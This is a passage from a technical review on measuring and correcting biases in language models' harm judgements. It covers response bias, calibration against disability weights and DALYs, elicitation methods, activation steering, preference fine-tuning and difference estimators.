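Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale and *θ* is the trait. The sign *k* is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for reversed ones, and *b* is the response bias, a pull towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. If *F* is the average answer to ordinary statements and *R* the average answer to reversed ones, the two parts are

*θ = m + (F − R) / 2*

*b = (F + R) / 2 − m*

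The same method would work for harm. Suppose a model rates its agreement from 1 to 5 with "This pesticide is dangerous" and "This pesticide is harmless", and answers 4 both times. Then *b* is 1 and *θ* is 3, the midpoint, so the answers show no view either way. An auditor who used only the first statement would conclude that the model considers the pesticide dangerous.

Among 20,993 people, average answers to ordinary and reversed statements were negatively correlated, between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five personality traits, as they should be if the trait drives the answers. Among the models, the correlation was positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. If *ρ* is this correlation, response bias accounts for a share of (1 + *ρ*)/2 of the differences between respondents, which is 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Five models gave every statement the same number, but the share for models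 is still 78% to 87% without them.

The standard reliability check, which tests whether answers to related questions agree, made the problem worse. Across 29 scales and tasks, the models looked more consistent when fewer items were reversed (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). On scales with hardly any reversed items, their reliability scores were high enough that psychologists would normally accept them as evidence of a real trait. On balanced scales, this consistency fell to about zero.

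Response bias was about half as large in the ten proprietary models as in the open ones, but still much larger than the average person's. It was larger on the risk tests than on the personality tests. Some models tended to give high answers and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree, learned in post-training, does not explain the bias. But all 56 models had some post-training, so the study cannot show how much of the bias comes from pretraining.

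The figure of 81% to 90% describes differences between models. If every model had the same exaggerated fear of pesticides, that fear would not add to the differences, and response bias could still explain 90% of them. An auditor should therefore also look at the average of *θ* across models. On the personality traits, that average was close to the midpoint, so the models showed little sign of a strong shared personality. Meyer and colleagues did not test judgements of harm to others. Their results are a good reason to distrust one-directional questionnaires, but do not show that every reported skew is an artefact.

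### Controls for an audit of harm judgements

These studies suggest several controls. Swapping the order of the options exposes a preference for an option's position, and pairing each statement with its opposite exposes a preference for high numbers or for agreeing. When Meyer and colleagues reversed the scale for every item, the link between one-directional items and apparent consistency remained. They suggest that reversing it for only half the items might work, but nobody has tested this.

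Paraphrasing shows whether the result depends on particular words. Alloula and colleagues tried three rewordings of their instructions, and most judges' accuracy hardly changed, so the style of the instructions is unlikely to explain their other results. The auditor should also place the question in different tasks, since the same model can value lives differently in a school essay and in a news article.

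With two option orders, two directions of wording, three paraphrases and two tasks, each hazard needs 24 prompts. Fifty hazards would need 1,200, which is affordable for most models. The auditor should report the spread of the answers as well as their average. If a model always chooses the first option, its answers average to a tie across the two option orders, which could be mistaken for a balanced judgement.

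A difference between tasks can be real, so a town that wants planning reports from a model should not average in results from thrillers. A skew that remains after all these controls is unlikely to come from the option order, the direction of the question or the wording, but it could still come from some feature that nobody varied.

### Searching for unknown biases

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to search for such features in another. It starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and pairs of answers in which one is better. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to appeal to one of these biases. When the judge model being tested wrongly prefers the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate. The teacher reads these explanations and proposes new biases, which then go through a separate test.

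For this test, the teacher adds the proposed bias to wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers. If the judge then makes more mistakes, the method adds the bias to its list and continues searching. It found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven fairly small open models. One was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. On average, the biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points.

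That average probably exaggerates the effect. The method keeps a bias if it increases errors at all, so some biases may have passed by chance. Lai and colleagues also measured the average increase on the same questions they used to choose which biases to keep, so it had to be positive. A fresh set of questions would give a fairer estimate. They did check that longer or altered answers could not explain the results, and they randomly swapped the positions of answers.

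An auditor could use the same approach to search for skews in harm estimates if the test items had known magnitudes. A teacher model could make the description of an accident more vivid or name a different company, without changing the number of victims. If the estimate rose, the auditor would have found a candidate skew to test with matched items. The search would still miss any skew that the teacher model could not recognise, including one that it and the audited model had both learned from the same text.

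## Calibrating against a reference scale

An audit can show that a model rates some harm too high, but finding the correct rating requires a reference scale, which is a set of items whose severity somebody has already measured. Suppose a model rates chronic back pain 6 out of 10 and the loss of a leg 8. Those ratings don't show whether losing a leg is a third worse or ten times worse, or how either compares with dying. A reference scale provides fixed end points, known spacing between the items, and a unit for adding harms together.

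Disability weights are the best-known scale of this kind for harms to health. A weight of 0 means full health, and a weight of 1 means a state equivalent to death. A year with a condition of weight 0.2 counts as the loss of 0.2 years of healthy life. An evaluator who can convert a model's ratings into disability weights can therefore combine injuries and deaths in a single total.

### From ten experts to 60,000 respondents

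The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), an international project that compares the damage done by different diseases, produced its first large set of disability weights in 1996. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) reports that ten medical experts set these weights by valuing 483 health states. The experts made explicit trade-offs between numbers of people for fewer than 1% of the states and placed the rest by eye on a visual scale.

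For its 2010 edition, the GBD turned to the general public. Its surveys described two people in everyday language, without naming their diseases, and asked which one was healthier. The 2013 edition added surveys in four European countries. Together the two editions drew on 60,890 respondents, according to *Mapping EQ-5D utilities to GBD 2010 and GBD 2013 disability weights* (Maertens de Noordhout, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2017).

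Deciding which of two people is healthier is easier than rating their health with a number, but the choice doesn't show how much healthier one is than the other. The GBD therefore also asked some respondents to compare two health programmes. One might prevent 1,000 rapid deaths and the other 5,000 cases of a milder illness. Someone who considers the programmes equally good is treating each case of the illness as 0.2 times as bad as a death (1,000/5,000).

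### A survey with death on the list

Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tried to do without the question about programmes by adding "full health" and "being dead" to the list of health states, so that the simple comparisons would include both ends of the scale. The list had 258 entries: 220 from the GBD, 11 new ones for environmental diseases, 25 from another health questionnaire, and the two end points. Nearly 6,000 people each judged 15 random pairs.

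Ock and colleagues then fitted a probit regression to a random 80% of the answers. This is a simpler relative of the Thurstonian model, and it gives each state a coefficient that reflects how often people judged it the healthier of two. They converted each coefficient into a probability *P* and rescaled the probabilities to run from full health to death. A linear rescaling of this kind is

*weight(x) = ( P(full health) − P(x) ) / ( P(full health) − P(dead) )*

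If *P* is 0.95 for full health, 0.05 for death and 0.68 for some illness, the illness has a weight of 0.27/0.90, or 0.3. The researchers used the remaining 20% of the answers to check how well the regression predicted choices it was not fitted to.

The resulting weights had a correlation of 0.80 with those of GBD 2010, which sounds reassuring. The weights for hearing loss are less so.

| Hearing loss | GBD 2010 | GBD 2013 | South Korea |
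|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.138 |
| Moderate | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.231 |
| Severe | 0.032 | 0.158 | 0.406 |
| Profound | 0.031 | 0.204 | 0.491 |
| Complete | 0.033 | 0.215 | 0.669 |

The Korean and GBD 2010 weights put conditions in a similar order but space them very differently. The Korean weight for complete hearing loss is 20 times the GBD 2010 weight. Of the shared health states, 85.5% had a GBD weight below 0.4, but only 30% had a Korean weight that low.

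The method probably explains part of the difference. Comparisons measure how reliably people can tell two states apart, not how much worse one of them is. Nearly everyone will agree that a person with slight hearing loss is less healthy than someone with none, and that agreement can widen the gap between the two states on the scale even if the loss is trivial. Ock and colleagues also fitted a version that used the question about programmes. Its correlation with GBD 2010 was marginally higher, but all its weights fell between 0.2 and 0.5. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence that a scale has the right spacing, whether the ratings come from people or from a language model.

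### From weights to life-years

Disability weights exist mainly to calculate disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life that a population loses. von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2020), in *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, set out the formulas. For an event or a new disease, they are

*DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability*

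*years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death*

*years lived with disability = new cases × disability weight × duration in years*

Suppose an industrial accident kills ten people who could each have expected to live 40 more years, and leaves 200 people with an injury of weight 0.3 for five years. The deaths account for 400 lost years and the injuries for 300, so the total is 700 DALYs. If a model set the injury's weight at 0.6, the total would be 1,000, and the injuries would appear to do more harm than the deaths.

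The formula also involves value judgements. Some studies take remaining life expectancy from a country's own records, while the GBD uses one idealized life table for everyone. An older method counts only the years lost before a fixed age such as 75, so a death at 80 adds nothing to the total. Researchers can also discount future years or give some ages more weight. An accident's DALY total can be compared with another total only if both were calculated by the same rules.

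### Calibrating a model's ratings

To calibrate a model, an evaluator mixes items of known weight, called anchors, with the new items and uses the anchors to interpret the ratings. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose anchors from one published set of weights, spread from mild to severe, and describe them and the new items in the same plain style.
2. Have the model rate the anchors and new items together, because seeing them side by side lets it compare them. Repeat this in several random orders and average the scores.
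3. Fit a map from scores to reference weights that preserves order, so that a higher score never gets a lower weight.
4. Test the map on anchors that played no part in fitting it.
5. If the errors are acceptable, apply the map to the new items.

The simplest map joins neighbouring anchors with straight lines. For a score *s* between two anchors with scores *s₁* and *s₂* and weights *w₁* and *w₂*, it gives

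*weight = w₁ + (w₂ − w₁) × (s − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁)*

The table shows six invented anchors, which a model has scored from 0 to 100. "Error before" is the error from using the score divided by 100 as the estimate of an anchor's weight. "Error after" is the error when the evaluator instead fits the map to the other five anchors and uses it to estimate that weight.

| Anchor | Model's score | Reference weight | Error before | Estimate when left out | Error after |
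|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Mild condition | 30 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Moderate condition | 50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Serious condition | 70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Very severe condition | 85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Death | 100 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

For the four conditions between the end points, the average error falls from 0.33 to 0.06.

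Suppose the new item, a lung injury from a chemical, scores 60. That is halfway between the moderate and the serious condition, so the map gives it a weight of 0.20. If a later survey puts its weight at 0.17, calibration has cut the error from 0.43 to 0.03. For 1,000 people who live with the injury for two years, the raw score implies 1,200 DALYs, the calibrated weight implies 400, and the survey's weight implies 340.

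All four calibrated estimates are too high because the true relation between score and weight is curved, and a straight line between two anchors lies above it. The scores in this example follow a sensitivity exponent of about 0.3, so a fitted power curve would be more accurate and give the lung injury a weight of 0.18. Small errors can still matter for mild conditions. For an illness that affects a million people, an estimate of 0.06 instead of 0.02 triples the estimated harm.

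### Skews that survive calibration

An order-preserving map can stretch or compress a scale, but it can't correct the order of two items that the model ranks the wrong way round. If the model had scored the moderate condition 72 and the serious condition 70, a standard order-preserving fit would give both the average of their weights, 0.20. That would double the moderate condition's weight and reduce the serious condition's by a third.

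The same limit applies to a skew towards vivid harms. Suppose reporting bias adds ten points to the score of anything that sounds like a news story. A vivid injury that should score 60 then scores 70, so the map gives it a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.20. An undramatic illness that correctly scores 60 still gets a weight of 0.20. Calibration has fixed the overall scale, but the vivid injury still looks 50% worse than an equally severe illness.

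To detect this, the evaluator needs both vivid and undramatic anchors at each level of severity. If vivid anchors left out of the fit come out above their reference weights, the evaluator can compare the errors with media coverage, as with errors in estimated deaths. The evaluator could then subtract the average excess from the scores of vivid items before fitting the map, and check the correction on further anchors. Six anchors would be too few to estimate both the curve and the excess.

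### How well such maps work for people

Health researchers have tried similar maps on human ratings, with mixed results. Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues asked people to imagine having various conditions and fill in the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. They converted the answers into "utilities", on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death, then fitted a smooth curve from the utilities to the GBD weights.

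In the first pilot study, 81 public health students judged four conditions, and the curve preserved their order. In the second, 393 people recruited mostly online judged some of 27 conditions, and the curve rose in some places and fell in others. Tension headaches had a mean utility of 0.35, which seems to imply a weight of 0.65, while the GBD 2010 weight is 0.04.

The first pilot's success is weak evidence, because four items fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. The second pilot had more conditions, but its participants and the way they answered were also different, so the number of conditions may not be the only reason it failed. Still, a calibration that looks excellent on a handful of anchors may fail on a few dozen.

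*Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey in which 677 residents of a poor suburb of Cape Town compared 51 health states in pairs. The researchers also measured ten anchor conditions locally by asking how many years of life people would give up to avoid each one. The two sets of answers were inversely related, so the researchers could not use the local anchors and anchored the comparisons to the GBD weights instead. Even then, the GBD weights accounted for only 44% of the variation in the local ones.

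A model can be inconsistent in the same way. Before relying on anchors, an evaluator could ask the model to rate them and then to choose between pairs of them. If the ratings and choices put the anchors in different orders, no single map will fit both.

### Harms and benefits that are off the scale

The map returns a weight for any score, whether or not the item belongs on the scale. If a model gives a wrongful arrest 60 points, the map rates it as bad as a health condition of weight 0.20, although no survey has compared the two. Extinction of a species and damage to a country's courts are even less like any of the anchors. Success on held-out health conditions is weak evidence that the map works for such harms, because the model may judge them by different standards.

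One remedy is to extend the reference scale with new human data. Ock and colleagues did a small version of this by writing descriptions of environmental conditions and mixing them with the GBD's. The resulting weights were 0.249 for severe annoyance and 0.275 for tinnitus. In a similar survey, people could compare a month in prison after a wrongful arrest with a month of various illnesses. They would have to judge which is worse instead of who is healthier, and they might reasonably refuse to put the two on one scale.

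The ends of the scale cause problems too. A disability weight cannot exceed 1, so the scale cannot represent conditions that people consider worse than death. In the second Belgian pilot, 16% of participants gave at least one condition a utility below 0. EQ-5D surveys do allow such values, but *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare* (2025) notes that their protocol lets respondents rate a state as at most moderately worse than death. At the other end, full health is the maximum by convention.

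That maximum makes disability weights a poor scale for benefits. They can measure the value of curing an illness, but not that of a concert, a shorter journey to work or a better education for someone who is already healthy. Money can measure more kinds of benefit, although what people will pay depends on how much they have. A model's prices would also need calibrating. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (2026) cites a laptop study in which GPT-3.5's estimates for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of what people would pay, so no single multiplier would correct every estimate even within that study.

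An evaluator who measures a drug's side effects in disability weights and its convenience in money still needs an exchange rate between the two units, and calibrating the side effects and the convenience separately does not supply one.

### Memorised weights

The GBD weights and the descriptions behind them are public, so they may be in a model's training data. The model could then recall an anchor's weight without judging the condition. Holding out some anchors would not reveal this, since the model may have memorised those too. The calibration would look nearly perfect on every published condition and could still fail on a new one.

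The differences between published sets offer a partial check for recall. A model that puts complete hearing loss at exactly 0.215 is probably recalling GBD 2013, because nothing in the description leads to that figure instead of 0.033 or 0.669. Rewording the descriptions makes recall harder. A better test uses conditions that people have valued but whose values were not public when the model's training data ended. New sets still appear, such as *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, which draws on 1,200 interviews about 102 health states. Each set is useful for this test only until developers train new models on it.

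### Whose values the scale contains

A calibrated model reproduces the judgements of the people behind the reference scale, including any that others would reject. Neethling and colleagues describe an earlier study in Zimbabwe, where local health professionals' rankings of the 1996 GBD conditions correlated strongly with the GBD's own (0.91) but only weakly with the general public's (0.34). The 1996 weights therefore seem to have represented a medical elite better than the population.

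The later surveys asked the public, but 57% of the GBD 2010 respondents had a tertiary education, compared with 3% of the Cape Town sample. The Cape Town residents gave an untreated forearm fracture a weight of 0.488, against 0.043 in the GBD. Neethling and colleagues conclude that people there valued physical mobility more than cognitive functioning. That makes sense where people depend on manual work, but some of the difference may be noise, because the same respondents ranked blindness as less severe than moderately impaired vision.

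Reference scales can also contain the kind of skew an evaluator hopes to remove. Drug addiction had a high weight in both the GBD and the Korean survey. Ock and colleagues suspect that stigma was partly responsible, because the descriptions of addiction named the drugs, whereas those of HIV did not mention HIV. A model calibrated to these weights could learn that stigma as if it were a fact about severity.

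Values also differ widely between countries. The worst state on the EQ-5D has a utility of −0.733 in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* and −1.026 in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L in Taiwan*. A new survey can also change the values within one country. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found that 5.1% of states were worse than death for people in England, compared with over a third in the existing value set for an older version of the questionnaire. These differences reflect both real disagreement and changes in method, and the published values do not separate the two.

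An evaluator can at least repeat the calibration with a second set of weights. Complete hearing loss in 1,000 people for 20 years comes to 660 DALYs with the GBD 2010 weight and 13,380 with the Korean weight. If the two weights lead to different decisions, the decision depends on the choice of scale, and improving the model will not settle it.

### GPT-5.4 and the value of a life story

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web found no study that tests a language model directly against disability weights or EQ-5D values. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices* comes fairly close. It had GPT-4 predict how 50 synthetic cancer patients, modelled on real ones, would trade survival against health limitations and cost. Researchers have tested the parts of the calibration procedure above separately, mostly on people, but nobody appears to have tested the whole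 procedure.

The most relevant evidence on a recent model comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 28 short life stories and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. About 2,900 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the same task, once answering immediately and once after reasoning. The researchers ran the model before publishing the human results, so it could not have memorised them.

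Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. The model was far more consistent than people, who made the same choice only 74% of the time when they saw a pair again four weeks later, so its higher agreement does not mean that it knows people better than they know themselves. After adjusting for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life most people truly prefer in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it. Both figures have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

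The study also measured spacing, which calibration requires. Abdel Haq and colleagues calculated how much income people and the model would trade for other features of a life. Dividing the model's valuation by people's gives a ratio of 1 when the two match. The ratios below come from the published regression coefficients.

| | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 1.4 | 2.3 |
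| Avoiding hardship at work | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting choices but worse at weighing one feature against another. Only the figure of 2.3 for longer life differed significantly from people's valuation, so the other gaps could be due to chance. An evaluator who looked only at agreement on choices would have picked the version that weighed features less accurately.

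The result is encouraging for calibration because the model's immediate answers were roughly on the human scale without correction. But the feature closest to a disability weight, a sentence saying the person was in good health, had too small and uncertain an effect on people's choices to allow a useful comparison. The order of the stories also affected the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Randomising the order kept this effect from favouring any particular life, but the effect could still distort a single comparison.

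Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that models learn these preferences from novels, obituaries and online discussions. They tested only post-trained models, since a base model may not give a usable answer when asked to choose between A and B. The preferences could therefore also have come from human feedback during post-training.

### Models and physicians

Matching the average of a reference group is less useful when its members disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 medical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 American physicians. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go. In 24 of the 50, no more than 70% of the physicians favoured the same option.

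Chandak and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each model and physician gives to four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in the patient's interest (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and fairness (justice). They labelled each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards each principle, scored these +1, −1 and 0, and took the difference *Δ* between the two options. If *p* is the probability of choosing the first option, then

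*ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J*

The estimated priorities are the fitted values of *w*, converted into shares that add up to 100%. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' pooled priorities than most individual physicians were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the pooled physicians.

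These shares depend on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the dilemmas, the top principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, but the models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed much less. The physicians were also volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, and patients might weigh the principles differently.

The models also failed to reproduce the physicians' disagreement. When Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to a model ten times, the typical model gave the same recommendation all ten times for most dilemmas, and the few changes in its answers were unrelated to how divided the physicians were. Adjusting such a model to the physicians' average priorities might change its recommendation, but a patient would still see one confident answer where a second doctor might well have given a different one. When physicians disagree, an evaluator could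 report the share who chose each option alongside the model's recommendation.

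## Changing the prompt, the model or the data

Calibration needs items whose severity somebody has already measured, and for many harms there are no such items. Without a reference scale, a user can still change the prompt or correct the finished ratings, and a developer can also change the model or its training text, but these methods address different skews.

| Correction | What it changes | What it could fix | What it leaves |
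|---|---|---|---|
| Several estimates per question | The form of the answer | Random error | A skew that all the estimates share |
| Statistics in the prompt | The facts behind one answer | Wrong frequencies | Skewed severity and weights |
| Steering | The model's internal numbers as it answers | Reactions to irrelevant cues | Errors that need new facts |
| Training on chosen preferences | The model's parameters | Unequal weights | Any skew in the chosen preferences |
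| Human labels on a sample | The average of many ratings | An average skew from any source | Errors in single ratings |
| Rebalancing the corpus | What the model learns from | Over-reporting | Facts that nobody writes down |

### Several estimates instead of one

Averaging several guesses from one person can be more accurate than using a single guess, so a user might ask a model for five estimates and average them. Suppose each estimate is the truth *t* plus a skew *s* and a random error *e*. The average of *k* estimates is

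*average = t + s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k) / k*

Averaging several of a model's estimates partly cancels their random errors but leaves the skew. If a model's estimates of the chance of a chemical leak are 2.8%, 2.9%, 3%, 3.1% and 3.2%, their average is three times the true chance of 1%. Asking for several estimates can reduce the skew only if the request changes how the model produces them.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether asking language models for several estimates makes their judgments less biased. The models gave either one number or, in a single response, five numbers with weights that add up to 1. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when it gave one number. When it gave five, they ranged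 from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

The main study covered five models, one of them at two reasoning settings. Results differed by model and by task.

| Measure | Where five estimates helped | Where they hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of an irrelevant number (0 = none, 1 = full) | Qwen3-8B: 0.95 to 0.34 | gpt-oss-120b: 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Error about an event the prompt said had happened | Claude Sonnet 5.5: down 4.2 points | gpt-oss-120b: up 10.7 points |
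| Error in combining a base rate with a test result | GPT-6.1 Sol: down slightly | Claude Sonnet 5.5: up 1.0 point; Qwen3-8B: up 0.6 points |

Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, and 11 confirmed an effect in some direction. Only one effect, the 10.7-point increase in error, was clearly larger than the minimum size set beforehand. The correct answer there was close to 100%. Estimates cannot go above 100%, so spreading five of them out may simply have pulled the average down. If so, the same problem would affect estimates for rare disasters, at the other end of the scale, by pushing the average up.

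A follow-up experiment tested the request for several estimates separately from the request for weights. Qwen3-8B and three models not in the main study updated a probability after seeing new evidence, and answered pairs of questions that gave the same facts in positive or negative terms. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Request | Updating a probability | Positive and negative wordings | Gap between the wordings |
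|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic first, then one estimate | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for weights increased all three errors. The averaging method did not cause the increase, because ignoring the weights in the same responses changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Several weighted estimates beat one estimate on the pairs of wordings, but mainly because Google's Gemma 4 improved by 31.5 points. For the other three models, the average error rose by 2.8 points.

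Working through the arithmetic gave the best results throughout, but these questions had answers that a model could calculate. The nearest equivalent for harm would be to ask separately for the probability, number of people affected and severity, then multiply them. Jhang tested only probabilities, so it is unknown whether this improves harm estimates, but it would at least show which part of an estimate is wrong.

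### Statistics in the prompt

A user who suspects that a model has learned a frequency from the news can put the recorded frequency in the prompt. Suppose a plant has a hidden leak on 1% of inspection days. A detector catches 90% of leaks and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other days. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability of a leak after an alarm is

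*P = b × h / ( b × h + (1 − b) × f )*

This comes to 8.3%. A model that assumed a base rate of 3% would calculate 21.8%, even if its reasoning were perfect. Supplying the true base rate would remove the whole error.

A model given the relevant figures still has to use them. When Jhang presented base rates and test accuracies as structured figures, the models in the main study did so well in preliminary trials that there was little left to test. Putting the figures into short stories made the task much harder for models that answered without reasoning. Their average errors ranged from 11 points for Gemma 4 to 26 for Qwen3-8B, while gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned first, was off by less than 0.1. These averages come from only eight stories and combine several answer scales.

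A model's answer can also repeat a number from the prompt. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, 14 of Qwen3-8B's 32 answers to these stories matched one of the percentages in the story. In a later experiment on four models, Jhang asked for answers on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead. When the prompt contained percentages, the share of responses that repeated a number from it fell from 31% to under 2%, but the average error rose by about 7 points.

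These experiments did not compare the same questions with and without a base rate, so they don't measure how much the base rate helps. A base rate can help only where records exist, which is also where a model is most likely to have learned the right figure already. Putting a death toll in the prompt also doesn't determine how bad the model rates each death, or whose deaths it weights more.

### Instructions and steering

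Another option is to warn the model about the bias. *CogBias* tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B by telling them, for example, to judge only on objective facts. Without such instructions, the models chose the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. The instructions raised their score for ignoring an option's position by 40.5 points out of 100. But accuracy fell by 4.4 points on tests of judgement biases, such as anchoring and sunk costs. Warnings may therefore reduce a model's tendency to pick the first option but fail to correct its estimates.

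The researchers also tried activation steering, which changes the model's internal numbers, called activations, while it generates an answer. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. One prompt said that vivid events often feel more frequent than they are, and its partner added that ease of recall is a poor guide to frequency. Averaging the difference in activations across many pairs gave a direction *v*. The researchers then subtracted a multiple of it from the activations *h*:

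*h′ = h − αv*

The parameter *α* sets the strength of the intervention. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32% in Llama and Qwen at the settings the researchers chose to balance bias reduction against ability.

*CogBias* also reports that Llama kept almost all of its ability on 25 benchmarks, but those tests used much weaker steering. The table shows the figures for biases of judgement.

| | Llama | Qwen |
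|---|---|---|
| Strength behind the 26–32% reductions | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Strength in the capability tests | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Bias reduction at that weaker strength | 6% | 14% |
| Average change on 25 benchmarks | +0.1 points | −19.0 points |

Qwen's score on a test of medical knowledge fell by as much as 50.5 points. Steering against social and answering biases lowered the score by at most about one point, again at a low strength. The evidence therefore does not show that Llama can lose more than a quarter of its bias without losing ability.

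Random directions worked about as well as the learned ones. At a strength of 1.5, none of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and the random direction did slightly better in three of them. The researchers accept that these results could come from a general disturbance of the model, though they think the learned directions also capture something about bias.

The scoring could reward such a disturbance. It counted an answer as a biased judgement if it differed from the model's answer to the same question without the trigger. A model so badly disrupted that it always gave the same answer would therefore score zero for bias. A better test for harm estimates would be whether steering brings them closer to recorded deaths. Users of most commercial models could not use steering, because they have no access to the activations.

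### Training on an assembly's preferences

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters permanently, whereas steering has to be applied every time the model runs. Mazeika and colleagues used fine-tuning to change the preferences that a model's choices imply, which they call utility control. They aimed to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent the population.

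The assembly was simulated. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers drew profiles from United States census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state. A language model played each citizen and voted for one outcome. If *K* citizens voted, the target was

*p = votes for the first outcome / K*

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose the first outcome with probability *p*. Using the shares instead of just the winner preserves some information about disagreement, so the model is trained differently on a 51–49 vote than on a 99–1 vote.

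On test questions, agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, which removed about two thirds of the disagreements. Mazeika and colleagues also report that political bias visibly decreased. Training can therefore change a model's preferences beyond the training examples, but these results don't show whether the exchange rates between lives became more equal.

The preferences come from a language model imitating Americans, and no person voted. The procedure only assigns profiles and collects votes, so it leaves out the discussion that distinguishes a real assembly from a poll. Any skew in that model passes into the target. Lu and colleagues found that models playing survey respondents gave different levels of support depending on the answer format, so a detailed profile does not remove a model's answering habits.

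Votes from real people would solve that problem, but the developer would still have to decide who votes. An American assembly might value American lives above others. Training on its votes would then replace GPT-4o's apparent preference for Nigerian lives with a preference for American ones, and the model would agree closely with its target in both cases. A developer who wants the model to value all lives equally could train it on that rule without an assembly.

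### Correcting an average with human labels

Sometimes the user needs only an average, such as the mean severity of 1,000 incident reports. A model can rate all of them cheaply, and people can rate a small random sample. The average difference between the human and model ratings in that sample (human minus model) is then added to the model's overall mean to correct it. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and in machine learning it is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference.

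Let *f* be the model's rating of a report and *y* the human rating. The corrected mean is

*corrected mean = mean of f over all reports + mean of (y − f) over the sample*

The second term estimates the model's average error. If the model rates everything two points too high, the first term is two points too high, the second is about −2, and the skew cancels. This works whether the skew comes from the training text, post-training or the wording of the prompt, as long as the prompt is the same for every report.

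Suppose the model's mean over all 1,000 reports is 6.2, and people rate five of them.

| Report | Model, *f* | Human, *y* | *y* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 4.8 | −1.2 |

The corrected mean is 6.2 − 1.2 = 5.0. The five human ratings alone would give 4.8, but with more uncertainty, because reports differ more in severity than in the model's error. The variance is 1.7 for the human ratings and 0.7 for the model's errors, so the standard errors are √(1.7/5) = 0.58 for the human mean and √(0.7/5) = 0.37 for the corrected mean. Without the model, people would have to rate about 12 reports to get a standard error of 0.37. If the model's errors varied more than the human ratings, the corrected mean would be less certain than the human mean. Five ratings are far too few in practice, since even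 these standard errors are rough guesses.

Subtracting 1.2 from every rating would correct the mean but not the individual ratings. For example, the model's correct 4 for the fifth report would become 2.8. The reports would also stay in the same order, so the correction would not help an emergency service decide which one to handle first.

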